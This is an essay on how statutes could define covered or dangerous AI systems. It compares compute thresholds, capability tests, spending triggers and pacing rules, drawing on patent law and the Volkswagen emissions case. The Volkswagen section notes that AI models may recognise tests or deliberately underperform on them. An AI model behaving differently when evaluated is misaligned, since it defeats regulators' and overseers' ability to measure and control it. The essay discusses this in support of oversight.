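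A bill that defines superintelligence by comparison with human performance would also have to say what tools the humans may use. ARC Prize took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's scaffold, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a third setup, the model could also write and run its own code, and ARC Prize cautions that its human players had no such tools.

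### Tests that leak and tests that wear out

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that a good score may reflect memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how ARC Prize guards against this by reporting top scores only on tasks it has kept from the public. Secret tasks are a problem for a legislature, because developers are entitled to know in advance what the law covers, and publishing the tasks is the obvious way to tell them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scored tasks secret but publish the method, the pass mark and sample tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Developers could then estimate their results without seeing the scored tasks.

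Tests also stop being informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so a benchmark can compare models only while they are in the middle of its range. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, timed on human experts, that the model completes with a given success rate, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that the staff were serious when they called the figure very noisy. A statute with a threshold of 24 hours could not have classified that model, because 24 hours falls within the confidence interval.

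Horizon estimates also depend on other choices in the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual testers, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of these variations changed the rate at which horizons double by much, which is reassuring for studying the trend, but a statute compares a single model with a fixed threshold, where the uncertainty is largest.

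Where a legislature sets the threshold also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, so a 20-minute threshold would sort models almost at random. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder.

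### Measuring research ability

Bills that list the ability to automate AI research as a forbidden trait depend on one of the hardest capabilities to test. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Computers can score a coding task automatically, but choosing a good research question takes judgement, and so does grading the choice. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, a result that depended partly on the graders' standards.

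Results also depend on whether the tasks come from a benchmark or from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch AI's benchmark index. A model may therefore meet a legal definition such as "can do the work of an AI researcher" on one set of tasks but not on the other.

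Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, already includes a threshold of this kind. It is met when AI capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR published an assessment of the same question on November 5. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The threshold is hard to apply partly because "capabilities progress", like "molecular weight", can be measured in several ways. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's progress on pretraining loss sped up without a matching jump in benchmark scores.

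Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because Anthropic controlled what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern and perhaps even a safety concern. A regulator, and any court reviewing its decision, would still have to see the evidence, in private if necessary.

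When its models outgrew the available benchmarks, Anthropic relied on opinion. One of its thresholds was whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic settled the question by asking its own researchers, who said no. They may well have been right, but a law that used this test would let a company's employees decide whether the law applied to their employer.

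### Volkswagen

Volkswagen built diesel cars that met American emission limits in the legal test but exceeded them in normal driving. Regulators measured the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In a notice of violation of September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency described software that recognised these conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

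Volkswagen broke the law even though its cars passed the test, because American rules already banned any device that weakened emission controls in normal driving conditions. Nvidia, by contrast, had found a gap in the law with its H20 chip. An AI law should likewise combine a test with a ban on building a system to behave differently during it. The ban is of little use without checks outside the test, like the ones in West Virginia. An AI model may also recognise a test or underperform on one without its developer intending it, and METR's *Notes* describe recent models as increasingly able to tell some kinds of test from others.

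The European Union added road tests for new car models in September 2017. Road measurements vary more than laboratory ones, and carmakers wanted time to adapt, so the EU at first let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. This raised the effective limit for a diesel car from 80 to 168 milligrams per kilometre. The allowance affected which cars passed more than most arguments about the limit itself could have.

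### What a legal test has to fix

Six choices decide what a capability test covers, and a statute should make them itself or name the agency that will.

| Choice | A workable rule for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|
| Task set | Secret exercises drawn from the danger the law names, with published samples |
| Budget | What a determined criminal group could afford, set in money because tokens keep getting cheaper |
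| Scaffold | The best one that the developer sells, uses itself or could reasonably expect others to build |
| Who runs it | A laboratory that the agency chooses and the developer pays, with access before release |
| Margin for error | A stated number of attempts and a stated allowance around the pass mark |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that its model is below the line if the result falls within the allowance |

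In patent law, courts presume that a granted patent is valid, so a challenger must prove it invalid by clear and convincing evidence. This presumption protects an owner whose patent has already been examined. An untested AI model has had no comparable review, and its developer holds most of the evidence.

AISI's figures are enough to work an example. Suppose a law says:

*"Covered model" means a model that completes, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.*

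At the current frontier, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours on 50 million. If one model had both results, each estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, going by ErnestScribbler's figure. That figure comes from METR's software tasks, so it is only a guide to the uncertainty in hacking.

| Budget | Estimate | Range | If the regulator must prove eight hours or more | If the developer must prove less than eight |
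|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 0.9 to 4.6 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 6.1 to 32 | Exempt | Covered |

The model, its weights and the wording of the law are the same in all four cases. If the developer runs the test and picks the smaller budget, the question of proof never arises. With the larger budget, the best estimate is well above the threshold, but a regulator with the burden of proof would still lose because the true figure might be as low as six hours. The choice of tasks could change the result again. If the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work were as wide for hacking as the one Naam found at OpenAI, 14 hours would fall to about 25 minutes, and the model would be exempt regardless of who had the burden of proof.

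A drafter can avoid much of this by doing what Teva's surviving claims did and dropping the estimate:

*"Covered model" means a model that completes any reference exercise in at least one of six attempts, on a budget of 50 million tokens for each attempt and with the best scaffold its developer offers.*

The clause needs no human timings or fitted curve. It counts random variation between attempts against the developer, so a model that completes the exercise on the sixth try is covered even if that success was luck. This is harsh on models that rarely succeed, which is tolerable if coverage means stronger security and more testing, but much less so if it means a ban. The clause also depends heavily on the choice of exercises. An exercise that is too easy would cover models that add nothing to what a competent hacker can already do, so the agency would first have to try each exercise on older,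 widely available models.

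## Layered and updated definitions

A capability test covers only the models that somebody runs it on, and a compute threshold covers only models that took a lot of computation to train. A drafter can use both, so that a system outside one definition may still fall within the other, and can let someone rewrite a definition when a gap appears. Patent owners have long used overlapping definitions and rewritten them to close gaps.

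### Graded claims and continuations

Courts judge the validity of each claim in a patent separately. If a court had found an older device with every element of Masimo's claim 19, Masimo could still have relied on claim 22, which also requires a thermistor and more LEDs. A statute with several definitions has the same protection if it includes a clause that keeps the others in force when a court strikes one down.

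A patent owner can also write new claims after seeing a rival's product. A continuation application repeats the description in an earlier application that is still pending, keeps that application's filing date and asks for different claims. In *Kingsdown v. Hollister* (1988), the Federal Circuit saw nothing improper in an applicant writing claims to cover a competitor's product. Many owners keep one application pending so they can do this.

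In September 2020, days after Apple launched its watch, Masimo filed the applications for both patents behind the import ban. The applications continued a chain that began in 2008, so the Patent Office compared their claims with the technology of 2008. Apple objected to the twelve-year wait, but the ban survived.

Claims in a continuation can't go beyond the original description, and courts refuse to enforce claims sought after an unreasonable delay. Jerome Lemelson filed applications in the 1950s and used continuations to obtain claims on bar-code scanning decades later. In 2005 the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that those claims were unenforceable. Patents on applications filed since June 1995 expire 20 years after the earliest filing date, so an owner who waits loses part of the patent's life.

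Continuations also weaken the public notice that claims are meant to give. A competitor who read all of Masimo's claims in early 2020 would not have found the ones later used to block imports of Apple's watches. Developers face a similar problem when a legislature lets an agency revise a definition. The legislature can reduce the problem by saying in advance what a revision may cover and by requiring notice before the change applies.

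### Several triggers joined by "or"

The first version of California's SB 1047 joined two triggers with "or", so a developer would have had to avoid both to escape coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, similarly suggests one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, because a model trained on specialised data can be dangerous in its field and still do badly on general benchmarks.

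Suppose a law has three triggers, each of which misses 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly covers 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the law's overall error rates depend heavily on how the triggers are combined.

| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 30% | 5% |
| Any of the three ("or") | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| All three ("and") | 65.7% | 0.01% |

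In practice, the errors of different triggers are rarely independent. A small distilled model can fall below a compute threshold, a parameter count and a spending threshold simply because it was cheap to make. A second trigger therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first, as when a capability test is added to a compute threshold. Adding triggers also catches more harmless systems, as the last column shows. Harmless systems vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so 14% of them could be a very large number.

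### A cheap filter, then a test

Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as a first filter because testing every model would cost too much. Only models above a compute threshold would be tested, so a dangerous model is caught only if it exceeds the threshold and the test detects it. If the filter and the test each independently miss 30% of dangerous models, together they miss 51%. The EU's AI Act catches some of the models that the filter misses by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk.

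The test also creates a bad incentive if only the developer runs it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a dangerous property brings a model under the law, its developer has a reason not to look for that property. They would rather have the law cover the developer first, then use the duties it imposes to find out what the models can do.

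A rebuttable presumption avoids part of this problem, because a developer who stays ignorant remains covered. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the developer can escape the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

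This presumption burdens developers of large but unremarkable models, who have to argue against it, and officials, who have to read their arguments. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly, which would help if the regulator can hire such people. The presumption also doesn't cover models below the threshold, so the Commission has to notice those models and make the case itself.

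### Definitions relative to the best models

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. They based the definition on capabilities because these relate more directly to risk than compute or spending does, though they concede that compute and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

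Suppose a law sets the threshold for a frontier model at the best score on a general index a year earlier. If the best model scored 130 a year ago and the best one today scores 155, a model that scores 140 is a frontier model, whatever it cost to train. A year from now the threshold will be 155, and the same model will no longer qualify, even though no lawmaker has changed a number.

Where the line falls depends on how fast AI progresses as well as on how dangerous the models are. If progress stopped, no model would outperform last year's best, so the Forum's definition would cover nothing, although the models would be as capable as before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would bring in more. In a fast year, a small company that distilled this year's leading model could easily pass last year's best and be regulated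 alongside the largest developers.

Developers also need to know which company is in the lead. A company knows its own scores but can't see a rival's unreleased model, which may be the best in the world. The Forum avoids this problem by referring to widely deployed models, but that leaves out models companies use only internally. Brundage and colleagues also limit their audits to models whose weights are private, because auditing a published model raises different problems. A statute that copied that limit would leave out published models, which are the hardest to control.

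A relative definition is difficult to engineer around because a developer would have to fall a year behind or deliberately do badly on the tests. Like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, it is better suited to duties meant for leading developers than to a danger that stays the same as the technology advances.

### Regulating the company

Each of these definitions needs a rule for where one model ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by regulating companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US banking and insurance laws already work partly this way, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the bank is run. Drug regulators, by contrast,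 look at individual products, which change little after they leave the factory.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is one of their main examples. This small model could beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A threshold based on the developer's spending would have covered it because OpenAI made it. Some risks, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems, also have nothing to do with a particular model.

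Company-based rules can also simplify the duties. A law that requires a report on each "new model" leaves room for argument about whether a fine-tuned or rescaffolded model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and report big decisions in between.

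A spending rule would also cover a developer that kept every model's training total below 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 would not apply to that developer, however large its revenue.

The obvious way around a spending rule is to divide the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that with only five to ten US firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice. Their argument covers sister companies, but not two unrelated firms that each spend $600 million and share their results.

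A company could also dispute what its spending was for. The sample wording counts only work on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, humanlike ability, so a company that spent $1.5 billion could fall below the spending threshold by classifying $600 million of it as work on narrow systems. The word "foreseeable" makes this harder because the company's stated purpose isn't decisive, but someone still has to inspect the accounts.

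The more serious weakness is that a company that spends much less could build a dangerous model. DeepSeek put the chip-rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, but that figure excludes earlier experiments, so it is a poor guide to the company's total budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They expect company regulation would still be necessary, because the leaders would also create risks, but they accept that it might not be enough.

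A law can also select companies by revenue, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has no revenue. Revenue is the better measure of whether a company can afford to comply, while research spending is the better measure of what it might build.

### Who may revise the definition

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. The powers in current law mostly do not extend that far.

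The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power granted in the Act. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 36% in three months and 59% in six. Rewriting the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities would take new legislation.

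From January 2027, California's Department of Technology can recommend changes once a year, but the Legislature has to pass them. A California statute normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes. A gap that the department reported in January 2027 would therefore usually stay open until January 2028, when the same capability might need a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier.

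It isn't clear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful lawmakers had in mind, which is a reason to raise it. Anthropic wants to lower it to 10²⁵ because capable models now fall below the current threshold. Both may be right about the facts, in which case any new value would reduce one error and increase the other, and the metric itself needs replacing. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

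Congress can let an agency update a legal definition, but the courts require the statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test has been easy to meet, and the Supreme Court last struck down a federal law for failing it in 1935. The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991). There, the Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban a drug temporarily, even though selling the drug then became a crime, because Congress had specified what the Attorney General must consider. In June 2025 the Court rejected another such challenge, six to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

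Two other decisions matter more for drafting. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance, so a general instruction to "ensure AI safety" probably wouldn't let an agency halt training runs. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but the Court accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, within bounds that judges enforce. A drafter who wants a flexible definition should therefore say expressly that the agency may revise it, and name the dangers a revision may address. Those dangers would limit later revisions much as a patent's original description limits its continuations.

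A statute could also lower its compute threshold automatically by a fixed factor each year. This needs no new decision, but the schedule could be badly wrong. If a law assumed sixfold progress each year and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would fall 216-fold in three years instead of 27-fold, making it eight times too low.

### Defining an activity

Some researchers want to pace AI progress, meaning to slow it deliberately, by limiting how much of a company's computing goes into making models more capable. That requires a definition of the work, and companies would have a strong motive to call their work something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wrote one with this in mind. They set three conditions:

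- limiting the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow progress substantially;
- this should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the definition;
- experts should mostly agree on how the definition classifies a given activity.

They note that one simple rule, counting everything an AI company does, meets all three. They then exempt narrow safety activities and narrow product development. These exemptions let a company use its remaining compute to improve safety and let outsiders keep access to its models, which spreads power and information. If auditors find the exemptions hard to judge, the drafter can drop one or both. The British ban on psychoactive substances is also a broad prohibition with a list of exemptions.

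Westover and Sheffield would rather count an activity that turns out not to speed up AI than exempt one that does. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is sensible for a rule that limits compute, but a researcher who finds a much better training method with a small experiment uses almost none of the company's allowance.

The safety exemption will attract most of the relabelling. Teaching a model to check its own work for mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and a better programmer. A companion proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and they name misclassified work and the use of outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most.

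They rely on auditing to make up for the unclear boundary. Each company would log its computing jobs with details of who ran them and on what data, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and describe around 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the chance that at least one of 30 draws would land on it is

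1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The chance is about 45% for a fiftieth. An auditor would therefore probably come across large-scale relabelling, but would still have to recognise it as capabilities work from the company's description. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid drawing a line between safety and capabilities research. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to safety work and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. The drawback is that everyone else would get it too, including anyone who would misuse it.

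Another option is to define nothing in advance and ask each company to convince independent auditors that its next model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects that nobody yet knows what a convincing case would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and the approach would be hard to turn into legislation. With a crude definition, outsiders can at least see when a company has broken it.

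### A sample layered definition

The following definition combines these methods. The figures are examples.

*This Act covers an AI system if any one of clauses 1 to 4 is true.*

1. *The system's developer, together with companies under common control, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year.*
2. *A model in the system took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, counting the training of any earlier model whose weights it builds on.*
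3. *A model in the system learned from the outputs of a model in a covered system.*
4. *The system completes a listed dangerous task in the agency's published test.*
5. *After public comment and 60 days' notice, the agency may change the figures and the list of tasks. It must exempt a system from clauses 2 and 3 if the developer shows that the system fails every test in clause 4.*

Clauses 1 to 3 are broad, so they should impose only light duties, such as reporting and letting the agency test the system. Clause 4 covers far fewer systems and can justify strict security or limits on release. The clauses resemble a patent's graded claims, except that a patent owner gets the same remedy for infringement of a broad claim as of a narrow one.

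| Change | How the definition responds | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture swap | No clause mentions a system's design | A design so efficient that a small firm stays below 10²⁵ operations, until the agency tests it |
| Distillation | Clause 3 covers the new model | A model whose developer conceals where its training data came from |
| More inference compute | Clauses 1 to 3 apply as before | A small firm's model that needs a larger budget than the test allows |
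| Split between firms | Clause 2 adds up the stages of training, and clause 1 adds up affiliates | Separate models from unrelated firms that a customer combines |
| New scaffold | Clause 4 tests the whole system | A scaffold that somebody builds after the test, around published weights |

Clause 2 counts earlier training because a model's training can be split between firms. If one firm pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated firm adds another 6 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, neither passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the law covers the finished model. The second firm has to comply, so it needs a right to the first firm's training figures. If the two firms train separate models that are dangerous only in combination, clause 2 covers neither. Clause 4 covers the combined system, but it puts the duty on a customer who may never have heard of the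 Act.

Most of the remaining gaps involve a small developer whose system nobody has tested. Clause 4 covers the system, but the agency can't test every model. It would have to rely on tips, routine checks of published models and a duty on developers to report when they have reason to expect a positive result. Large companies have far less room to avoid the definition, because clause 1 covers whatever they build.

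That also makes clause 1 the most over-inclusive as written, since it covers a large company's spam filter as well as its best model. This does little harm if the company reports on its systems as a whole and the agency asks about only a few. Under clause 4, a drug company's chemistry software might complete a listed task, and the company would have good reason to object if its duties went beyond keeping the software secure.

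Clause 3 would catch more harmless systems than any other clause. The Act would cover, for example, a chain of dental clinics that fine-tuned a small chatbot on 2,000 sample conversations written by a leading model. An exemption for small training sets wouldn't work, because researchers have distilled highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. The agency could instead fine-tune popular small models as hard as it can, test them, and publish a list of those that still fail every dangerous task. It could then exempt anything built on the listed models until better fine-tuning methods appear.
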